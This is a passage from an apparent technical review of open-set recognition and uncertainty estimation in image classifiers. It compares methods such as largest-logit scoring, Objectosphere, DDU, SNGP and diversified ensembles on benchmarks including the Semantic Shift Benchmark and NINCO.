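Averaging over plausible codes and weights improved both scores, but the biggest improvement came from making the network reconstruct its input and then measuring distance. The entropy score improved much less with the generative network, because entropy still depends only on the probabilities of the known classes.

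Mundt and colleagues write that the Weibull score performed best in all cases, but their figures contain exceptions. For example, an ordinary network trained on digits rejected 91.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images by entropy and 87.6 percent by the Weibull score. Entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty, and they did not test mutual information, so the experiment does not quite compare distance with epistemic uncertainty. The unknowns also came from different datasets, so a network could reject an image of a house number because it is a colour photograph rather than because of what it shows.

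### Better classifiers detect more

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at spotting unknown ones. Across three training methods and several standard datasets, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for unknown ones was 0.95. One might have expected the opposite, because a network that is very good at its known classes could have specialised in them.

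Vaze and colleagues then asked how much of the progress in open-set recognition came from better classifiers. Researchers had usually compared new methods with a baseline that scores an image by its top softmax probability, but the published baseline figures came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues trained the baseline for 600 passes, with stronger data augmentation and other standard improvements. They also tried scoring images by the largest logit instead.

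The table compares these baselines with ARPL+CS, one of the best specialised methods at the time. For each class, ARPL+CS learns a point that represents everything outside that class, and it also trains on generated confusing examples. Like the baselines, it used the improved training.

| Dataset | Known/unknown classes | Published softmax baseline | Improved training, softmax | Improved training, largest logit | Improved training, ARPL+CS |
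|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6/4 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| House numbers | 6/4 | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6/4 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4/10 | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4/50 | 0.805 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| TinyImageNet | 20/180 | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.825 |

Most of the improvement came from training. On TinyImageNet, changes to training raised the AUROC by 0.25 with the same softmax scoring, and switching to the largest logit added only 0.003. With equal training, the specialised method had practically no advantage on average.

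Accuracy and detection are correlated, but they don't always improve by similar amounts, or even together. In a step-by-step breakdown on TinyImageNet, a longer and better training schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and the AUROC by 0.052. Two later changes, a gradual start to training and label smoothing, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but the AUROC by 0.048. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. In *probly*'s 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC for similar unknown classes from 0.872 to 0.767. The two studies used different smoothing strengths and scores, but evidently a change that helps accuracy in one setting need not help detection in another.

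On ImageNet, the correlation across very different architectures fell to 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99. Vaze and colleagues note that the trend is less clear at very high accuracies.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than their analysis of the features. They argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so low confidence from these networks should be a better sign of an unknown class. This argument is weak because calibration on known classes implies nothing about unknown classes, as the results of Lyu and colleagues show.

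### Why the largest logit helps

In a network without constant terms in its last layer, the logit for a class is

z_c = w_c · φ = ‖w_c‖ × ‖φ‖ × cos(angle between w_c and φ)

where φ is the network's list of features for the image and w_c the class's weights. If the features are half as strong, every logit is half as large. Logits of 8 and 2 then become 4 and 1, and the top softmax probability changes only from 0.998 to 0.95, which still looks confident. The largest logit falls from 8 to 4.

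Vaze and colleagues tracked the length of φ while a network learned six CIFAR-10 classes. At first it was similar for known and unknown classes, but during training it grew much more for the known ones. Longer features reduce the training loss on an image that the network classifies correctly. On a difficult image they can increase the loss because they also raise the logits of wrong classes, so the network learns to produce shorter features for such images. It then tends to produce short features for unknown classes too. The length of φ alone separated images of known and unknown classes very well.

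The largest logit can have a higher AUROC than softmax and still be worse for some purposes. In an early version of the TinyImageNet experiment, its AUROC was 0.696, against 0.689 for softmax. But softmax was slightly ahead, by 0.514 to 0.507, on a measure that also counts whether accepted images get the right label. Under that measure, rejecting an image of a known class loses nothing if the network would have misclassified it, and softmax is better at finding such ambiguous images.

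### Easy and hard unknown classes

In one split of CIFAR+10, a network learns airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and the unknown classes in the test include bees, porcupines and babies. An AUROC of 0.98 on such a test might reflect differences in background or texture. A network trained on only four kinds of vehicle is unlikely to have learned what makes something a new class.

Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which grades unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. One part uses bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The network learns 100 species, and an unknown species counts as hard if it shares many attributes with one of them. Other parts use aircraft and car models.

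For ImageNet, they added up the distances in the class hierarchy from each unknown class to all 1,000 known classes, then chose 1,000 classes with large totals as easy and 1,000 with small totals as hard. An unknown class that closely resembles one known class may therefore still count as easy if it is far from the rest.

| Data | Largest logit, easy | Largest logit, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
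|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.755 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
| ImageNet | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.740 |

For birds and aircraft, "hard" includes classes of medium difficulty. Detection was worse on the hard classes in every comparison, even for birds, where the classifier was 86 percent accurate on known species. The unknown classes' similarity to the known classes mattered much more than their number. On ImageNet, increasing the number of random unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the difference between easy and hard classes.

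### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain how these detectors work. Under this hypothesis, an unknown object gets a low score because the image lacks features of the known classes, not because the network detects anything new about the object. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may have features for muzzles, ears and whiskers but none for hooves. It can flag a picture of a table because the picture contains no muzzle, but it can't use a horse's hooves to recognize that the horse is unknown.

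If this hypothesis is right, detectors will miss three kinds of unknown input. The first comes from a class that shares most of its features with a known class, such as a new species of shark. The second comes from a class that has all the features of a known class plus extra ones. If horses are known and zebras are not, a zebra should pass as a horse, because its stripes do not lower any score. If zebras are known and horses are not, a horse should be easier to detect, because it lacks the stripes expected of a zebra. The third is an image that contains both a known and an unknown object, such as a car with a mattress tied to its roof. The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when a known object is partly hidden, because some of its features are missing.

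Vaze and colleagues found that unknown classes produce short feature vectors, which fits the hypothesis well. So does Bendale and Boult's observation that very small objects produce low activations, even though a small object is not necessarily new. The lower scores on hard classes also fit, but they are weak evidence, because almost any detector would reject an unknown bird less reliably if it resembled a known one.

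Swapping which of two similar classes is held out, such as horses and zebras, would be a sharper test, but averaging over random splits hides any asymmetry between them. Researchers could also use the bird attributes to test for asymmetry by comparing unknown species that lack a feature of their nearest known relative with unknown species that have an extra one, while keeping the number of differing attributes the same.

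However, the developers of PostMax, a 2024 scoring method, found that unknown classes had longer features than known ones on large datasets, so PostMax divides the logits by feature length. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) found shorter features for unknown classes in ordinary networks, yet PostMax was among the best scores in their ImageNet tests. Dividing by feature length discards the signal that made the largest logit useful on CIFAR-10. Feature length may be only a rough measure of familiarity, since an image with traces of many known classes could have long features without resembling any one of them.

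The supervised classifiers of Li and colleagues and of Balachandran performed better than real detectors do with the same features, which also narrows the hypothesis's scope. It may accurately describe the largest logit without setting a limit on every detector that uses the same network.

### Training on background classes

A network might learn to reject unknown classes by training on examples that belong to none of its classes. Akshay Dhamija, Manuel Günther and Terrance Boult proposed two training losses for this in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). Both losses use background images, which later researchers call "known unknowns".

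The entropic open-set loss treats images of known classes in the ordinary way. For a background image, it is smallest when the network gives every known class the same probability:

loss = −(1/K) Σ_c log p(class c)

The loss for a background image is the average negative log probability over the classes. With ten classes, it is 2.3 if every probability is 0.1, and about 4.2 if one class has a probability of 0.91 and the rest have 0.01 each. Features of length zero make all the logits equal, so the loss indirectly encourages short features for background images.

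The Objectosphere loss adds a term that encourages this directly:

- for a known image, max(0, ξ − ‖φ‖²)
- for a background image, ‖φ‖²

If ξ is 100, features of length 6 add a penalty of 64 for a known image and 36 for a background image. Training therefore pushes the features of known images to a length of at least 10 and those of background images towards zero. This is intended to keep the features of images from classes missing from both sets near zero too.

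van den Bergh and colleagues tested the Objectosphere loss alongside outlier exposure, which is almost the same as the entropic loss. They also tried adding an extra output for background images, so that a network with K known classes has K + 1 outputs. For comparison they trained two kinds of network without background images, and they combined all five with five ways of scoring an image.

As the threshold changes, their main measure plots the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images that it wrongly accepts. The area under this curve is high only if the system both classifies and rejects well.

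On small CIFAR tests, background images increased this area by up to 5.9 percentage points. Three further tests on ImageNet used known, background and unknown classes that were increasingly similar. On the two harder tests, outlier exposure and the Objectosphere loss generally did worse than ordinary training.

They call the cause magnitude collapse. If a background class looks like a known class, training pulls the features of both towards zero. Images from the known class then resemble background images and become harder to tell apart from other known classes, and no later scoring method can restore the lost information.

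They reproduced the problem with handwritten characters, using digits as the known classes, the letters a to m as background and n to z as the unknowns. The background letters "i" and "l" look like a 1. At their chosen threshold, networks trained with the two losses accepted and correctly labelled only 58.1 to 88.7 percent of the 1s, depending on the method, compared with more than 96.7 percent for most other digits. Much of this difference would be lost in an average over all digits.

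The extra output avoided the collapse because it also rewards high confidence on background images. High confidence requires features of reasonable length, so training does not push the features to shrink. On the hardest ImageNet test, combining the extra output with PostMax improved results by 8.3 percentage points, while PostMax made the results of the Objectosphere loss worse. Switching to a transformer gave broadly the same ranking on the middle test.

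This is consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that a network with an extra class failed to reject hamsters because its background images showed cups and skyscrapers. The ImageNet tests used systematically chosen background classes, which were probably more representative of the unknowns. A car's designers can collect pictures of many objects that fall off trucks, but they cannot know how closely the next one will resemble those in the pictures.

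### Near and far unknown classes in 2026

The recent *probly* paper compares 23 uncertainty methods, most of them on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It divides the unfamiliar images into "near" and "far". The near sets are SSB-hard (the hard ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark) and NINCO (64 hand-checked classes). The far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures (close-ups of surfaces).

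A single ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.777 on the near sets and 0.779 on the far ones. A deep ensemble reached 0.783 and 0.820, so disagreement between networks helped on the far sets but hardly on the near ones. Methods that use credal sets had the best results, 0.806 on the near sets and 0.828 on the far ones.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the AUROCs of four methods that use mutual information:

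| Method | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.717 | 0.849 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.799 | 0.842 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.707 | 0.840 | 0.791 | 0.769 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.692 | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.774 |

All four methods did better on NINCO, a near set, than on either far set, so near sets are not always harder. SSB-hard was by far the hardest set for all four. In 2021, Vaze and colleagues reached 0.728 on their hard ImageNet classes with the largest logit of a single ResNet-50. The ensemble's 0.717 is slightly lower. That difference means little because the training differed, but it is no evidence that mutual information has made hard unknown classes easier to detect. The comparison does not include vision-language models, which learn from far larger collections of images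 and captions.

The choice of uncertainty measure can matter as much as the choice of method. Replacing mutual information with a measure that counts disagreement only when ensemble members predict different classes lowered the ensemble's AUROC on SSB-hard from 0.717 to 0.663. For most images, familiar or not, all the members predict the same class, so this measure is zero and cannot rank them. Mutual information also reflects differences in the probability the members assign to that class.

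### Known classes among the unknowns

A test image can be labeled unknown even though it shows a known class. For example, a photograph labeled as an unknown plant may also contain a bee. If "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes, a network that answers "bee" with high confidence is right, but the test counts its answer as a failure.

Suppose a detector separates real unknowns from familiar images perfectly, but a tenth of the supposed unknowns show known classes and get the same distribution of scores as familiar images. Its measured AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The detector could exceed this figure only by scoring some known objects as unknown. These labeling errors matter most when researchers compare good detectors, because their effect may be larger than the differences between methods.

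Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to deal with this. They inspected each of its 5,879 images to make sure none contained anything from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also released checked samples from eleven older test sets. The inspection of NINCO's images may partly explain why detectors score higher on it than on SSB-hard. Another possible reason is that SSB-hard's classes were chosen for their similarity to known ones, and the two explanations can't be separated using the scores alone.

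A network can also learn the unknown classes during pretraining. Vaze and colleagues found that one transformer detected unknown ImageNet classes better than its accuracy would predict, but it had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that included those classes. They avoided this overlap in their bird classifier by starting from a network trained without labels on photographs of places, rather than one trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same birds.

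### Choosing a threshold

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system must use a single threshold. If scores for familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed with the same variance, an AUROC can be converted into a detection rate at a given threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, the ensemble's AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard corresponds to detecting only about 20 percent of unfamiliar images. Its AUROC of 0.849 on NINCO corresponds to about 43 percent, and an AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to about 75 percent.

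The value of an alarm also depends on how rare unknown classes are. If a system with the SSB-hard detection rate processes 10,000 objects, 100 of them from unknown classes, it detects 20 of the unknown objects and raises 495 false alarms. A driving system that braked for every alarm would be unusable, and a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more unknown objects. Most published tests use equal or similar numbers of known and unknown images, which makes the same detector look far more practical.

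Researchers use different information to choose thresholds. Mundt and colleagues used only familiar images, reasoning that unknown ones aren't available in advance. Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax on a sample of images from unknown classes to find a reasonable overall sensitivity. Such a sample helps if later unknowns resemble it, but a threshold tuned on tables and rocks may be far too lenient for a new species of shark.

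## Experiments that change the model's inductive bias

Two networks can fit the same training images equally well and still treat a night scene differently, because their designs make them rely on different properties of an image. Researchers can study this by changing the design while keeping the training data the same. If uncertainty on unfamiliar images then stays low, they need to check whether the predictions are right, because the change that the network didn't respond to could be either irrelevant or important.

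### A layer that ignores the amount of light

In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) gave an image network a first layer that responds to edges but not to the overall amount of light. They trained the network only on daytime images and tested it on night images.

If E is the brightness at a point and E_x is how fast it changes from left to right, the layer computes

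W_x = E_x / E

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 120 and 80 by day. Their difference is 40 and their average is 100, so the ratio of difference to average is 0.4. At night, with a tenth of the light, their brightness falls to 12 and 8, but the ratio is still 0.4. An ordinary edge detector would measure an edge of 40 by day and 4 at night.

The layer does the same for vertical changes and for changes in colour, then combines them all into a single map of edge strength. It then takes the logarithm and normalises each image. Training also sets the scale at which the layer detects edges. A fine scale keeps more detail, while a coarse one suppresses more noise. The scale the network learned from daytime images was also the best one for night images.

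Lengyel and colleagues tested the layer on photographs of ten kinds of common object, with 1,000 daytime training images per class. They also trained networks with and without lighting augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of the training images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no lighting augmentation | 79.0 | 36.0 |
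| Ordinary, with lighting augmentation | 80.4 | 48.3 |
| Light-invariant layer, no lighting augmentation | 79.7 | 53.6 |
| Light-invariant layer, with lighting augmentation | 81.5 | 59.7 |

The four networks' accuracies are within 2.5 percentage points of each other by day, but at night the best network is almost 24 points more accurate than the worst. Daytime test images would therefore have been of very little help in choosing between them. The layer improved night accuracy more than augmentation did, and the two worked best together.

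Lengyel and colleagues also tried layers that additionally ignore shadows or the colour of the light source, but these were less accurate at night. Such layers miss edges between weakly coloured surfaces and seem to amplify noise in dark areas.

The layer also helped a network trained on daytime street scenes assign a class to every pixel of night images. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The layer raised it from 34.1 to 41.6 percent on one set of night images and from 30.6 to 34.5 percent on another. The best methods that had trained on night images reached 49.4 and 42.5 percent, so the layer's built-in assumption made up for only part of the missing night data.

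Lengyel and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, so any conclusion about it must be inferred from their other results. On computer-generated images, the layer brought the network's internal activations for dark scenes closer to those for normally lit ones. A detector that measures distance from the training features would therefore probably flag fewer night images. This reduction would be only partly justified, because the best network still misclassified 40 percent of night photographs, compared with 19 percent of daytime ones. If the network's average confidence matched its daytime accuracy and stayed the same at night, it would be about 22 percentage points too high for the night photographs.

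The layer's physical model assumes matte, opaque surfaces and a single, even light source. Headlights and street lamps violate the last assumption, which may explain some of the remaining errors. Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge that the layer removes useful colour information, and that simply adding the original colours back as extra inputs made performance worse. Because the layer outputs only edge strength, it might produce much the same output for a red traffic light as for a green one in the same position. If every network in an ensemble began with this layer, they would all lose the same information, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

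Later work develops the same idea. *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) combines changes to the images with changes to the model, again without night data, and reports large improvements at night. *Learning Physics-Informed Color-Aware Transforms for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2025) uses the ratio of colour values in adjacent pixels, which cancels the illumination if both pixels receive about the same light. It aims to brighten dark images, not to recognise objects in them. *FOUND* (2025) trained an object detector on clear daytime scenes and reports that mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, rose by 2.2 percent on clear nights and 2.1 percent on rainy ones. Its main measure is again accuracy, so the effect on uncertainty is still an inference.

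### Keeping different inputs apart

The light-invariant layer is designed to give nearly the same output for images that differ only in brightness. Ordinary training can have a similar effect by accident. A classifier needs to keep only the properties that separate its known classes, so it may give an unfamiliar image almost the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. This would explain why Li and colleagues could hardly distinguish the features of unfamiliar dogs from those of familiar cats. When the features of two groups overlap completely, no score computed from them can separate the groups.

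One remedy is to require distances between features to reflect distances between inputs. If f(x) is the list of features for input x, the bi-Lipschitz condition is

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

where d is distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse. If K_L is 0.5, two images at a distance of 10 must have features at least 5 apart. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the image from moving its features a long way, which would make the network fragile.

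Many networks can approximate this condition with residual connections, in which each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input instead of replacing it. If the corrections for any two inputs at distance d differ by at most cd, the outputs are between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. Spectral normalisation keeps c small by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch any vector.

The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, one layer preserves at least half the distance, but ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth of it. Batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, also affects the bounds because it can stretch distances. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points this out and extends spectral normalisation to cover batch normalisation.

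### Three ways to use the distances

DUQ, a method from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), learns a centre for each class in feature space. Its confidence is close to 1 when an image's features lie near a centre and falls towards 0 as they move away. To preserve distances, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the training loss, which discourages the features from changing too much or too little when the input changes. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, penalising only one of these gave significantly worse uncertainty estimates than penalising both.

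DUQ can't distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. Suppose the centres for the digits 1 and 7 are at −2 and 2 on a line. An image that could be either digit has a feature value of 0, and an unfamiliar image has a value of 4. Both are 2 units from the nearest centre, so DUQ gives them the same uncertainty.

SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer. As with the RBF kernel discussed earlier, the prediction becomes uncertain when the features are far from those of the training data. Both parts are necessary. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* reports a toy experiment in which a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network was certain even far from the training data. When the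 network had residual connections and spectral normalisation, the uncertainty was close to ideal.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue that a special output layer is unnecessary once the features preserve distances. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits a normal distribution to the training features of each class. A low density for an image's features under these distributions indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output indicates whether the image is ambiguous.

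To test whether DDU separates the two kinds of uncertainty, Mukhoti and colleagues created Dirty-MNIST, which contains equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits and ambiguous ones. They made the ambiguous digits by blending the internal codes of two digits in a generative model and decoding the result. The unfamiliar images showed clothing, and the table gives the AUROC for separating them from both the clear and the ambiguous digits.

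| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation (DDU) | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did not distinguish some clothing images from ambiguous digits in any of the three networks. Feature density separated the groups almost perfectly, but only in the network with residual connections and spectral normalisation. In LeNet, a small early network, feature density did worse than entropy.

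The three networks differ in more than how well they preserve distances, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. In the same experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit on stretching, c, to 3, the value that cross-validation favoured. When c is 1 or more, the argument about residual layers gives no positive lower bound, so the evidence that the method prevents collapse is empirical.

In a more controlled comparison using CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalisation to a residual network raised the AUROC of feature density from 0.961 to 0.979 for house numbers, but only from 0.909 to 0.913 for CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those in CIFAR-10. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was about 0.865 with or without spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation. But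 the residual network was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 (96.0 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for VGG-16), and Vaze and colleagues found that better classifiers tend to be better at detecting unknown classes.

A single DDU network performed about as well as an ensemble of five. Both DDU and the ensemble's mutual information distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.913. Both methods did poorly on ImageNet-O, a set of unknown classes chosen to be difficult for networks trained on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, DDU had an AUROC of 0.594, and the mutual information of an ensemble of three had 0.555.

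Separating the two kinds of uncertainty proved useful for choosing which images to label. Mukhoti and colleagues started each network with 20 labelled digits and a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. At each step, the network requested labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty. The network that used feature density was 70 percent accurate with 240 labelled images, while the one that used softmax entropy never exceeded about 50 percent. Entropy is high for ambiguous images, and labelling those did little to improve the network.

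Later researchers have found DUQ hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not work well on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the revised DUQ reached a mean AUROC of 0.887, close to DDU's 0.896, but its results varied about four times as much between runs. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that spectral normalisation works only with residual layers, and proposes a method that relaxes the distance condition and works with other architectures. In 2026, *probly* still included both DUQ and DDU. It used DDU's feature density as epistemic uncertainty but DUQ's distance as total uncertainty, because DUQ doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric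 uncertainty.

### Unfamiliar but correct

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether these methods' uncertainty scores identify wrong predictions under covariate shift. They call this calibration, but most of the methods do not output probabilities, so they measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one.

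The experiments used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, corrupted street photographs, and a driving simulator. The researchers trained networks to label every pixel of simulated midday scenes, then lowered the sun in steps to just below the horizon and added increasingly heavy rain.

| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged street photographs | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
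| Dropout sampling | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

MIR makes the network reconstruct its input so that the features keep more information, then measures feature density. In the simulator, DDU did slightly worse than chance: it tended to score misclassified pixels as slightly more familiar than correctly classified ones. Ordinary softmax entropy, which takes no extra work, did far better. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but in the simulator the two were practically equal.

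DDU had nevertheless been the best single-network method in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests on damaged CIFAR-10 images. Those tests involved telling damaged images from clean ones, whereas Postels and colleagues tested for wrong predictions. Feature density can overstate the uncertainty for a stretch of road at dusk, which may have unusual features but still be easy to label. It can also understate the uncertainty for a pixel on the boundary between a pedestrian and a wall at midday, which may be hard to label even though its features are common.

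DDU is designed for users to check the density first and then rely on softmax entropy for images that pass. Postels and colleagues, however, ranked predictions by density alone, which leaves out the softmax entropy that might have caught errors on familiar-looking pixels. Their results still show that a user can't treat low density as a sign that a prediction is wrong.

The choice of distance also causes problems. In the earlier example, darkening a road image moved it a distance of 30, while adding a small mattress moved it only 5. If the network preserves distances to within factors of 0.5 and 1.5, darkness must move the features by at least 15 and the mattress can move them by at most 7.5. The network must then respond at least twice as strongly to darkness as to the mattress, but a driver would want the opposite. Postels and colleagues also suspect that pixel distance is not meaningful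 for images. In their experiments, strengthening the constraint on the features clearly improved ranking only for MIR.

### Ensembles that share a shortcut

An ensemble does not require choosing a distance, but its members can still agree on the wrong answer. In the DUQ paper, deep ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates on the two crescents, and Mukhoti and colleagues suggest this is because all the members generalise in the same way. A similar problem arises when several cues predict the label equally well in training.

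Suppose an ensemble of networks learns to distinguish swans from bears, and all the bears in the training set are brown. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly. A polar bear has the colour of a swan and the shape of a bear. If some networks rely on colour and others on shape, they will disagree, and mutual information will be high. If they all rely on colour, they will confidently agree on "swan".

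Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which features networks rely on. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one artificial dataset, one of the 50 features separates the classes with a single straight cut. Each of the other 49 also determines the class, but the two classes alternate along it in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

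They also made images by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digits were much simpler.

Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image a trained network used by shuffling one half among the test images, so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs barely changed its accuracy or logits. The network had never learned to use the photograph, so it did not weigh the two cues against each other and was as confident when a 0 appeared above a truck as when a 0 appeared above a car.

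Low uncertainty is not justified here, because the training data leave at least two rules plausible, one based on the digit and one on the photograph, and these give different answers when the cues conflict. This uncertainty is epistemic by definition. The ensemble does not capture it because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, keeps producing the same rule. Shah and colleagues report that ordinary ensembles did not solve the problem on their datasets.

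The preference for simple cues can reduce accuracy even on familiar data. In another dataset, the simplest feature allowed at most 95 percent accuracy and the more complex ones allowed 100 percent, but the networks still relied on the simplest.

It is less clear how often this happens outside such constructions. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions apply more widely, and they use the swans and bears only as an illustration. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) note that much of the evidence comes from partly synthetic datasets, because it is hard to define a "feature" in ordinary images. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Ensembles can also help when a shortcut disappears, as Izmailov and colleagues found with the digits that had ten revealing pixels.

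### Training networks to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method that forces ensemble members to use different cues. It trains the first network in the usual way. The second network has to fit the same training data while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled, unfamiliar images. With two classes, its loss has an extra term for each unfamiliar image:

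agreement = −log( p₁(A) × p₂(B) + p₁(B) × p₂(A) )

Here p₁(A) is the first network's probability for class A, and the other probabilities are written the same way. If both networks give class A a probability of 0.99, the term is about 3.9. If the second network instead gives class B a probability of 0.99, the term is 0.02. A constant α sets how much disagreement counts relative to fitting the training data.

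In their illustration, the first network recognises an African crowned crane by a simple feature that a porcupine also has, so it labels the porcupine a crane. If the porcupine is among the unfamiliar images, the second network must give it a different label, so it has to find a different feature, such as the beak or the red throat pouch. The networks' disagreement reveals the uncertainty even if both are wrong about the porcupine.

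Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the method encourages networks to use different features. They also report that it reduced reliance on shortcuts and improved uncertainty estimates and OOD detection on several datasets. A user with a few labelled examples from the new conditions can also select the network that does best on them, as a car's engineers might do with labelled night scenes.

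Training the two networks to disagree requires unfamiliar images, which raises the same difficulty as choosing stand-ins to train a Prior Network. Training both networks at the same time was unstable, so Pagliardini and colleagues train them one after the other, which takes longer.

The method can also create unjustified uncertainty. If the unfamiliar images include pedestrians at night and the first network classifies them correctly, the extra term still pushes the second network towards a wrong prediction. If the two networks then give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the mutual information is 0.92 bit, the same as for an image on which the cues really conflict. The second network might even satisfy the loss without learning a new cue, by detecting that an image is dark and reversing its prediction.

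Adding networks does not always add variety. With only two classes, three networks that each give a definite answer can't all give different answers for the same image. If every pair has to be compared, the number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 10 for 5 networks to 1,225 for 50. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) addresses how to make diverse ensembles practical at larger scales.

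Pagliardini and colleagues also discuss an earlier method by Damien Teney and others, which trains varied classifiers on top of a single fixed network. Training several small classifiers takes less work than training several whole networks, but the classifiers can use only the features that the shared network has kept. For example, none of them can use shape if that network discarded it.

### When house numbers look more familiar than the training data

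Feature collapse and shortcuts both arise because a classifier keeps only what helps it tell its classes apart. A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, but it can still fail to recognise unfamiliar ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood would accept the house numbers and reject many of the familiar photographs.

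The result is particularly striking for normalising flows. A flow transforms an image x into a code z of the same size through a series of reversible steps. It has a simple distribution for the codes, usually a normal one, and calculates the likelihood of the image as

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term accounts for how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space around the image. Because every step is reversible, two different images can't have the same code, and flows preserve all the information in an image. They still assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images, so preventing information loss is not enough to prevent this.

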